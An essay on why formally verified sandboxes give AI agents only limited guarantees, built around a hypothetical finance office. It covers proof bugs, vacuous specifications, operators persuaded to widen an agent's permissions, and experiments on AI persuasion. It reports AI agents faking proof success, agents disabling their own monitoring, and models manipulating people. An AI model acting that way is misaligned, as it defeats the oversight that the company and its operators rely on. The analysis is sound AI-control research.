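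These faults probably don't affect proofs written in good faith. According to Lean's September 2026 release notes, the three faults fixed that month can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input and matter when proofs come from an untrusted source. An AI system that writes the proof for a sandbox may be such a source.

Software with a correct checker can also report wrong results if the code around the checker is faulty. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a program that was deliberately altered to print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The program still passed verification because the verified part decided correctly and the code that misreported its decision was unproved. The project then extended verification to cover the step that chooses which verdict to report.

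### Proofs of the wrong property

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they did not take the property they had proved to include this requirement, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The finance office's property has the same gap. It allows the sandbox to pay a genuine invoice for 480 twice, because both payments are within the limit and go to an approved supplier.

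*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports similar omissions in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. A prover confirmed all 49,280 logical conditions that the software had to meet. But one program, which sets up encrypted connections, combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when it calculated its keys. When it connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Tests also showed that an encryption routine worked correctly only for the smallest of its standard settings.

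The agents had proved only that both programs were free of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow. Nobody had specified the properties that failed, so the proofs didn't cover them. Testing against an independent program caught the key error because that program's developers had interpreted the standard separately. If one agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misreading can end up in both.

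### A specification that was true of nothing

Moon and Varshney found a subtler fault in their PocketFlow work. They found it by comparing runs where the AI models that derived the safety policy could see the existing code with runs where they couldn't. In both cases, the models started from a template listing what the policy could refer to: the files the agent had read, the tools it had called, the number of steps it had taken, and the limits on each. One clause required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list.

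One of the two test agents looks up documents before it answers a question, and its code is supposed to let it read only approved ones. The template had a field for tool calls, but none for documents read or the list of approved documents.

Models that couldn't see the code reused existing fields. They recorded each document in the tool-call field and used the list of approved tools as the list of approved documents. The names were misleading, but the clause now required every document the agent read to be approved, and the proof had to establish this.

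Models that could see the code took the names literally. Reading a document isn't a tool call, so they left the tool-call field unchanged at every step. The field was always empty, so the clause about "every recorded tool call" applied to nothing. Dafny accepted the proof even though this clause didn't restrict which documents the agent could read.

A statement about every member of an empty list is called vacuously true. In the finance office, let *R* be the list of recorded payments, and let *xᵢ* and *pᵢ* be the amount and payee of the *i*th one. Treating the limit L and the approved list A as fixed for simplicity, the property "every recorded payment is permitted" is

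for every *i* from 1 to |*R*|, *xᵢ* ≤ L and *pᵢ* ∈ A,

where |*R*| is the number of payments in the list. To violate it, *R* must contain a payment that is too large or goes to the wrong payee. If the program never adds anything to *R*, then |*R*| = 0 and no such payment can appear in it. The property then holds even for a sandbox that makes every payment the agent requests:

| Request | What the sandbox does | *R* afterwards | Is every recorded payment permitted? |
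|---|---|---|---|
| 480 to an approved supplier | Pays | Empty | Yes |
| 10,000 to an approved supplier | Pays | Empty | Yes |
| 1,000,000 to a stranger | Pays | Empty | Yes |

The faulty specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks. The first checked that the specification was well formed. The second stripped the proof of most of its content and required the result to fail. The third had an AI model insert a plausible error into the proof and again required it to fail. Both damaged proofs failed, but they did so because the damage affected the general reasoning about how the framework runs. No check tested whether each safety clause had anything to apply to.

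They propose adding such a check, which for the finance office would require a possible run in which *R* contains at least one payment. The check would catch the empty list, but it would miss a sandbox that makes every payment and records only the permitted ones. To rule out such a sandbox, the company has to prove either that every payment order appears in *R* or, more simply, that the orders themselves satisfy the policy. Moon and Varshney's theorem is of the second kind, because it concerns the events the software emits.

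As another test, Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose and rerunning the verifier. If the company deletes the sandbox's limit check and the proof still succeeds, the proof never depended on that check. They also found a small flaw in Chapar, where an example program checked a condition that was always true at that point.

The PocketFlow fault arose only when the models could see the code, which Moon and Varshney's normal process prevents. Four runs on two agents are too few to show how common such faults are. Still, passing the verifier and several automatic checks does not show that a specification restricts anything.

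### What the model of the machine leaves out

Proofs about software usually describe an idealised computer. In one of the Verdi bugs, code generated from a verified program crashed when one of the copies fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The code ran out of a type of working memory that the proof had not modelled.

Besides the hardware, low-level code and start-up code already mentioned, seL4's published list of assumptions covers the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. The proof doesn't model the caches, but assumes that the kernel manages them correctly and that they don't affect the kernel's behaviour. Further work can shorten the list. For example, an automatic tool now verifies the machine code that the compiler produces at moderate optimisation settings, so seL4's guarantees no longer depend on the compiler being correct.

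In an older version of the list, the research group Trustworthy Systems spells out the assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it works as specified, and that it stays within its operating conditions. If any of these conditions fails, correct software can do the wrong thing. Suppose the finance sandbox stores its limit as 50,000 cents and a memory fault flips one binary digit. The stored limit could become 4,244,304 cents, and the verified check would allow a payment of 4,000,000 cents.

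Some assumptions also restrict how the owner may use the system. seL4's confidentiality proof requires that devices have no direct access to memory and that the kernel deliver no signals from devices to programs, according to 2013 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre where the team worked. If an owner enables either feature to support new equipment, the proof no longer applies, even though the kernel's code is unchanged.

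Timing is harder to deal with. When two programs share a processor, one can affect how quickly the other runs, for example through the caches, and the second may be able to infer something about the first one's data. This is a side channel, a route for information that the system's designers didn't intend. Philipp's project used testing tools to look for timing leaks in much of its cryptographic code, because a proof that a program computes the right answer doesn't cover how long it takes.

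In the finance office, a side channel could reveal salaries from a payroll system on the same computer without directly breaking the payment limit. But if it revealed the bank password, and the agent could reach the bank by another route or give the password to someone who could, money might leave without passing through the sandbox.

### Does a more capable agent make these faults worse?

Moon and Varshney argue that a mismatch between the specification and the running software leaves an audit trail and can be repaired, even as agents become more capable. Past failures partly support this. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Lean's developers issued a fix for the Collatz fault an hour after receiving the report, according to their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

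But people can fix only the faults they know about. Moon and Varshney themselves mention a security flaw in Linux, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. Known faults can persist too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* notes that one of the proof-checker errors it describes had already been reported, with a proposed fix, but was still there.

A more capable agent could search harder for such faults, and the lean-zip experiment suggests that this search now takes little effort. The company can search first by having strong AI models attack the sandbox before it goes into service. It can give them the source code, the specification and unlimited attempts on a test copy, which a confined agent may lack. This testing should remove many ordinary bugs, but it is less useful against a missing requirement, because an automated search can't recognise a permitted action as a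 failure unless someone has stated what the company wanted.

The reply is weaker when AI agents also build the sandbox. Early in Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some conditions told the prover to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the shortcut, but the agent then began excluding code from the proof. A more capable agent might make fewer honest mistakes but find better ways to make an unfinished proof look complete.

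Using several AI agents to check one another doesn't fully solve this. Almost all the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* ran on the same model, so agents that never saw each other's work could still make the same mistake. The paper suggests using a model from a different family for one member of each pair.

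## What remains of the guarantee when people act on the agent's words?

Each failure described so far came from a fault, such as a bug, a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about the machine. Even if the sandbox has none of these faults, a swindler can still get paid, because the finance agent is allowed to send messages and the operator may act on them.

### Sending a message is a permitted action

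Suppose the finance office adopts the message limits described earlier, which allow ten messages a day, each under 200 words, to the operator only. No policy of this kind can distinguish a message that talks the operator into something foolish from a harmless one, because it checks only the recipient, the length and the day's count. At any given moment, it either permits every message to the operator of under 200 words or blocks them all. If it permits an honest warning about an invoice, it would also permit a lie about that invoice in its place. A proof that uses havoc semantics can't distinguish the two either, because it must hold for every message the agent could write, whatever the message means.

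This is why Moon and Varshney write that "truthfulness, non-deception, and non-manipulation lie outside this scope by design". Elsewhere they add resistance to persuasion to the list. I think they are right not to interpret the agent's output. If a proof relied on interpreting messages, someone would have to show that the interpretation was correct for every message an unknown agent might write, and the guarantee would be no better than that argument.

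Moon and Varshney list the failures they most want to prevent, including unauthorised network connections, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems. All of these require the agent to cross the boundary, so Moon and Varshney conclude that an agent can't cause them through the verified layer, however capable it is. This is correct for a fixed policy, but if an operator can approve new network destinations, a persuasive agent may be able to get the operator to authorise a connection that the policy would have blocked.

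### A fraud in which every step is within policy

Suppose a swindler gets an invoice from "Hartwell Cleaning", a firm that doesn't exist, into the folder the agent reads. The limit is 500, and Hartwell is not on the list of approved payees.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Limit afterwards | Hartwell approved? | Within policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Reads the invoice | 500 | No | Yes |
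| 2 | Agent | Tells the operator that Hartwell now cleans the office and needs adding to the list | 500 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Operator | Adds Hartwell | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Agent | Pays Hartwell 480 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Agent | Tells the operator that Hartwell will bill yearly from now on, for more than the limit | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Operator | Raises the limit to 50,000 | 50,000 | Yes | Yes |
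| 7 | Agent | Pays Hartwell 40,000 | 50,000 | Yes | Yes |

The company has lost 40,480, but the proved property holds throughout. The companion result, that no request from the agent changes the limit or the list, also holds because the operator made both changes.

An operator who reads the agent's messages before deciding on the limit or the list can be influenced by them. The company therefore can't also prove the stronger result that the messages make no difference to either. That result would be a form of non-interference, the property that seL4's developers proved for programs running on their kernel. The company wouldn't really want it anyway, since the agent is no use to an operator who ignores everything it reports.

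Let L₀ and A₀ be the initial limit and list. The proof still guarantees that if the sandbox ever makes a payment above L₀, or to a payee outside A₀, an operator must earlier have issued a command that changed the limit or the list. The agent's requests can't change L or A, so without such a command both would still equal L₀ and A₀ at the time of the payment, and the policy would have required the payment to respect them.

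The agent can't exceed its starting permissions without a person's help, and if the sandbox logs commands, the company can find out who helped and when. This is an improvement over giving the agent unrestricted access to the bank, which would have let it pay Hartwell 40,000 straight after reading the invoice. But it falls well short of guaranteeing that no money is lost to fraud.

### An operator who may do anything

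How often real operators would be persuaded by the agent is a question for experiments. A proof requires an assumption about the operator, and the most cautious one is that the operator, like the agent, may issue any command within their authority at any time.

Let *R* be the set of states the system can reach from its starting state through any sequence of agent requests and operator commands. A property that doesn't mention the current limit or list, such as "no payment exceeds 500", holds in the worst case exactly when the sandbox can't emit an event that violates it from any state in *R*.

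An agent is unlimitedly persuasive if, for every command an operator can issue, the agent can send a permitted message that leads the operator to issue that command and no other. If some state in *R* allows a violation, some sequence of requests and commands leads to that state. An unlimitedly persuasive agent can make the requests itself and obtain each command with a message, so it can cause the violation. If no state in *R* allows a violation, even this agent can't cause one, because the system stays in *R* whatever the operators do.

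Against an agent of unlimited persuasiveness, the guarantee therefore covers only what no operator has the power to undo.

For the finance office, this is easy to work out. Suppose the sandbox makes at most 20 payments a day and no operator can change that number. The worst case then depends on what else operators can change:

| What operators can change | Largest payment | Most that can leave in a day | Who can receive it |
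|---|---|---|---|
| The limit and the list | Any amount | The whole balance | Anyone |
| The list, and the limit up to 5,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | Anyone |
| Only the limit, up to 5,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | The original suppliers |
| Nothing | 500 | 10,000 | The original suppliers |

The top row is the system described at the start of this example, so in the worst case its sandbox puts no useful bound on the company's losses. The bottom row gives the strongest guarantee, but the company couldn't pay a new supplier until someone installed a new version of the sandbox.

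The engineer who installs the sandbox can also undo the guarantee. If that engineer reads the agent's reports, they are an operator too, and the calculation has to include them. It should probably include them even if they never read anything the agent writes, because an agent that can persuade the operator of anything can persuade the operator to persuade the engineer. In a small company, this reasoning may take in everyone. The guarantee is then likely to be reduced to mundane limits, such as that no more than 60,000 can leave an account holding 60,000 until someone pays more in.

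No agent has unlimited power to persuade, and the assumption is meant as a worst case. But the same calculation applies to a dishonest operator working with the agent, and companies already have to plan for dishonest staff.

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee doesn't weaken as agents become more capable. This is true of the figures in the table, because they already describe the case where the agent gets whatever it asks for. But the promise "no payment exceeds 500" does weaken if an operator can raise the limit, because a more persuasive agent is more likely to get it raised.

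### Modelling people as a set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible way to include people in a proof. They expect that a guaranteed safe AI system will often need a world model that covers human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can build one that is both highly accurate and open to human inspection. A model that accurate would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to prove the safety specification for every behaviour in the set. The model doesn't have to include how likely each behaviour is, although a behaviour may itself involve chance.

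Let *B* be the set of behaviours for the operator. Each member *b* is a rule that gives the operator's response to everything they have seen so far. The proof then has the form

for every *b* in *B*, the system with operator *b* satisfies the specification.

This applies to the real operator only if the operator's behaviour matches some member of *B*. If *B* contains every possible rule, a match is certain, but the operator is then unconstrained, as in the previous calculation. A smaller *B* lets the company prove more, but it might not include the real operator's behaviour.

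If a proof must allow for anything a human might do, almost no useful system can be proved safe. Suppose an agent advises a nurse on doses, and the model allows the nurse to give any dose of anything in the cupboard. Nobody can prove that no patient will receive an overdose, even if the agent's advice is perfect or the agent is switched off. Similarly, an unconstrained operator in the finance office might add Hartwell to the list without receiving any messages. Worst-case analysis therefore can't distinguish a dangerous agent from a silent one. To tell them apart, the company would have to compare what the operator does after reading the agent's messages with what the same operator would have done otherwise, which requires a theory of how messages change behaviour.

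A restricted set brings such a theory in as an assumption. For example, the company might assume that whatever the agent has written so far, and whatever it writes next, the operator will approve a fraudulent payee at most 1% of the time. The chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is then at most

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. At ten messages a day, a hundred attempts take two working weeks.

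To keep the chance below 1% over a year of 2,500 messages, the company would need an operator who gives way no more than about four times in a million. Confirming that rate experimentally with 95% confidence would take about 750,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the trials would cover only the messages someone thought of trying, while the proof depends on the rate holding for every message, including those that only a more capable agent would think of. The rate is therefore an unproved claim about psychology, and it is part of the trusted base, along with the hardware and the start-up code.

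Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, defends guaranteed safe AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point about models is that they can be imprecise as long as they are right. A model that puts a temperature below 50, without giving an exact value, supports a proof if the temperature does stay below 50. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The set *B* is one if it includes everything the operator might actually do.

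But Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their differences. She also doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. The finance office has only one operator, so there are no differences to average out. Even a large group may not help if the same agent writes to all of them, because averaging works best when people's choices are largely independent.

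This concession is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the proposal. Ammann says the proposal is aimed at AI systems that people may no longer be able to deal with directly and safely, partly because such systems might exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post quotes this passage and asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the answer is to use such an AI only for tasks where people can prove its solution both correct and unique, the commenter wants to know what fraction of economically valuable work that covers. I think this is the right question. The commenter expects that guaranteed safe AI won't handle the exploitation of psychology at all.

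Another commenter suggests assuming that people are safe from any attack of fewer than *N* bits of information. This builds on Ammann's suggestion for stopping an AI from hiding messages in its answers. If there is a proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. People could then use the AI up to *N* times. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and that a thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year.

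The finance agent's messages would far exceed such a limit. A 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can carry about 2,000 bits. Even a single bit can do harm when nobody can prove the answer correct. If the operator asks whether Hartwell is a genuine supplier and acts on the reply, a wrong "yes" puts the swindler on the list.

Moon and Varshney suggest filling the gap with statistical methods, which can bound how often a language model's output breaks a given rule. A future theorem might combine such bounds with the proof about the boundary. This could be useful, but a statistical bound holds only for a particular model and range of inputs, so it would stop applying whenever the model was upgraded.

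### Three routes through people

In the Hartwell fraud, the operator changed the agent's permissions. An operator can also approve a single action, or act outside the system on the agent's advice.

A change of permissions does the more lasting damage of the two that pass through the sandbox, because one successful message lets the agent keep paying Hartwell until somebody notices.

Approving actions one at a time reduces what the agent gains each time it persuades the operator. Suppose the sandbox holds any payment that breaks the limit or the list until the operator approves that exact amount and payee, and each approval works only once. Twelve such payments to Hartwell then require twelve approvals, which give the operator twelve chances to become suspicious. In the worst case, however, the operator approves everything, and the bound on losses is the same as with no approval step.

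OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's automatic monitoring can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The person approving may therefore be the last check before something irreversible happens.

A person who approves an agent's action first needs to see what they are approving. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where an attacker can make the approval request misdescribe the action. Its system takes the recipient and amount from the pending action itself and displays them on a card outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. The system cancels the action if either detail changes after the user approves. Without the card, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the language model. With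 it, none succeeded. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

The tests used a simulated user, however, so they show that the card presents the right evidence but not that a person would draw the right conclusion from it. Irshad and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't influence what the user asks for, which excludes social engineering of the user's own instructions. In the finance office, the card would correctly display a payment of 40,000 to Hartwell Cleaning, and an operator who already believed Hartwell was legitimate would approve it.

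Permission changes and approvals of single actions both pass through the boundary, so the sandbox can record them and enforce limits on them, such as the fixed cap of 5,000. It can do neither when the operator acts outside the system. If the operator reads the agent's message, logs in to the company's online bank and pays Hartwell directly, the sandbox emits no payment event. Its records show only a message of acceptable length to an acceptable recipient.

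The company loses the money whether or not this breaks the assumption of effect exclusivity. If the payment counts as an effect of the agent, the assumption is false, because the agent has moved money without using the payment action. If the payment counts as the operator's action, the assumption may be true, but the proof doesn't cover the payment.

The worst-case figures given earlier also don't hold when people act outside the system. The bound of 100,000 a day applies only to payments made through the sandbox, so an operator with an unrestricted login to the same bank account can exceed it in one transfer. A complete calculation would have to include everything the operator can do with their passwords, keys, signature and telephone, much of which has nothing to do with the agent's permissions. Taking away the agent's tools doesn't solve this, because an AI that can only answer questions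 could still persuade the operator to act.

### Persuasion without lies or bad intent

The argument so far applies whenever the agent's output changes what the operator does, even if the agent doesn't lie. In the Hartwell example, the agent may have believed the invoice and passed on what it read.

A message can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. The agent might accurately report that an invoice from Hartwell is 12 days old, that its terms include a fee for payment after 14 days, and that Hartwell is not yet on the approved list. It might leave out that the folder contains no contract with Hartwell and no record of any cleaning. An agent that knows 20 relevant facts and reports five of them can choose from 15,504 selections. Some would lead the operator to approve the payee, and others would lead the operator to ring the office manager. Even a proof that the agent never states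 a falsehood would not limit which facts it chooses to report.

Good advice can also lead to losses. Suppose the sandbox blocked 40 payments last month for exceeding the limit, and 39 of them were for genuine invoices. The agent accurately reports this, and the operator sensibly raises the limit to 5,000. The next month, a dishonest supplier who has been on the list for years sends a false invoice for 4,800, and the agent pays it. A rule against any message that leads an operator to widen the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss, but would also have suppressed a useful report. The company wants its operator to be persuaded only by good reasons, and nobody knows how to write that as a specification.

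Agents can also misunderstand people. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had read routine instructions as permission that nobody had given them. A verified sandbox defends well against this kind of error, as long as permissions change only through the operator's commands. If the finance agent takes "please get these invoices sorted by Friday" as permission to exceed its limit of 500, the limit doesn't change and the sandbox blocks the payment. But if the operator misreads a message from the agent and raises the limit, the sandbox enforces the new limit.

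## How well can AI systems persuade people?

Only experiments can show how often operators would give in to an agent. Most experiments on AI persuasion have tested members of the public on political questions, though some have used quizzes or small sums of money. Other evidence shows how carefully people check the actions that coding agents ask them to approve. None of these people was a trained operator guarding a company's bank account, but the results give little reason to assume that operators would give in as rarely as 1% of the time.

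### How far a conversation moves opinions

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue by text with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect of persuasion is

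(average final rating after a persuasive conversation) − (average final rating without one),

where the second average comes from a control group. An effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved at all.

The average effect was 9.4 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. GPT-4o moved people 41% further by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message it had written. An agent that can answer an operator's objections is therefore probably more persuasive than one that can only file reports.

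Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, party and initial opinion, made them less than half a point more persuasive, although many people worry about AI systems tailoring arguments to each reader. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The final stages of training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a company can't judge how persuasive its agent is from the model's size, and a routine update from the supplier could change how persuasive the agent is.

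The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

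The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An agent that makes many claims to persuade an operator may therefore mislead them even if nobody has told it to lie.

Other researchers have also found large effects, but they disagree about the causes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American policy questions. One was whether immigrants living in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. Conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the video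 lasted a minute at most while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lin and others, which found that chatbots could shift voters' attitudes in three elections.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the models did not outperform people in some direct comparisons, and attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context.

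### AI systems against expert persuaders

Whether 10 points is a lot depends on what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. They offered most groups prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

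| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
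| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

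Participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

The finance office's limit of ten messages a day, each up to 200 words, allows the agent 2,000 words a day, about as many as the unrestricted AI wrote in a whole conversation. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. Judging roughly from these figures, a tighter limit would probably make the agent less persuasive, but not harmless.

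The models in this contest were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have superseded these and the ones in the other persuasion experiments described here, so current models may well be more persuasive than those tested.

### From opinions to actions

People often hold opinions without acting on them, and an operator has to act, by approving something, to harm the company. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can persuade people to act. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

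The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions. It was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A company that ranked agents by how far they move opinions would therefore learn little about which ones would obtain more approvals.

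The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The equivalent in the finance office is an operator who already half believes that Hartwell Cleaning is genuine and needs little persuasion to add it to the list.

AI also outperformed professionals at raising money. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the share that people gave away by 6.6 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 points.

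An operator judging whether an invoice is genuine can be right or wrong, unlike someone deciding whether to sign a petition or donate money. In this respect, the experiment closest to the operator's job is a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some participants had a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers paid the human partners for successful persuasion, and say earlier comparisons, including a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others, may have underestimated how persuasive people are by not doing this.

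| Who argued, and for what | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% |
| A person, for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude, for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person, for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's bad advice lowered participants' accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as a person's did, even though the researchers had warned them that the advice might not be helpful. In a follow-up experiment, bad advice from another model, DeepSeek v3, lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. But Claude's good advice also helped more than a person's, so an operator who ignored the agent altogether would make more mistakes too.

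*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering finance, health and public policy. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one fund, or read cards that favoured one fund. Those who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to the favoured fund, and to stake a small bonus, which they believed to be real money, on their chosen strategy.

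The researchers told the model to manipulate some participants, for example by appealing to fear or guilt. With others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent information. In the policy studies, it used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Yet the model was often equally successful under both sets of instructions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A filter that removed manipulative language from an agent's messages might therefore do little to reduce the agent's influence.

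The effectiveness of persuasion also varied by subject and country. Persuasion worked best in finance and worst in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A company would be unwise to use a figure from any one of these experiments in a proof about its own staff.

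### Do the effects last?

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the later contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later.

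This decay is less reassuring for a sandbox than for an election a year away. If an agent persuades an operator on Monday to raise the payment limit to 50,000, the limit stays at 50,000 even if the operator has forgotten the argument by Friday.

### How people handle approval requests

In the persuasion experiments, people usually had one question to consider and several minutes to discuss it. An operator may have to decide on dozens of requests while doing other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the company's coding agent asked users before running commands or changing files, the users developed approval fatigue. Over time, they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

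Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

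Fatigue can explain the decline but not the low starting point. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it properly, may explain some of the rest. The setting may too, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

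Most of the testers approved the dangerous command even though nobody argued for it or answered their doubts about it.

Many users also widen the agent's permissions on their own initiative. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect let the agent run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people often grant too much when requests overwhelm them. They also found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered and offered no way to give it in advance. An operator tired of approving genuine invoices for 600 might raise the limit to 50,000 without the agent's encouragement.

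People pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. When Claude Code proposed a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may often have wanted the work done differently rather than spotted a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. If requests to add a new payee are rare, they probably resemble plans more than routine commands.

### Would a trained operator resist?

These results probably exaggerate the danger to a well-run finance office, because a change of opinion affects a decision only if it moves someone past the point at which they would act. Suppose operators approve a payee when they are at least 80% sure it is genuine, and a message from the agent raises their confidence by 10 percentage points. Only operators who were already between 70% and 80% sure will change their decision.

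Some experiments also prevented fact-checking, which is an operator's best defence. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window. A finance operator, by contrast, can phone the office manager and ask who cleans the building. Knowing the subject helps too. In the contest with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

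The stakes were also low. Someone who signs a petition or gives away part of a £1 bonus loses almost nothing if the argument is bad, whereas an operator who pays a swindler 40,000 may lose their job.

People can also learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the quiz, participants at first followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than human advice, but this gap shrank by about a point with each question. After participants had confidently kept a correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed 60.5% of its later advice, down from 72.6%.

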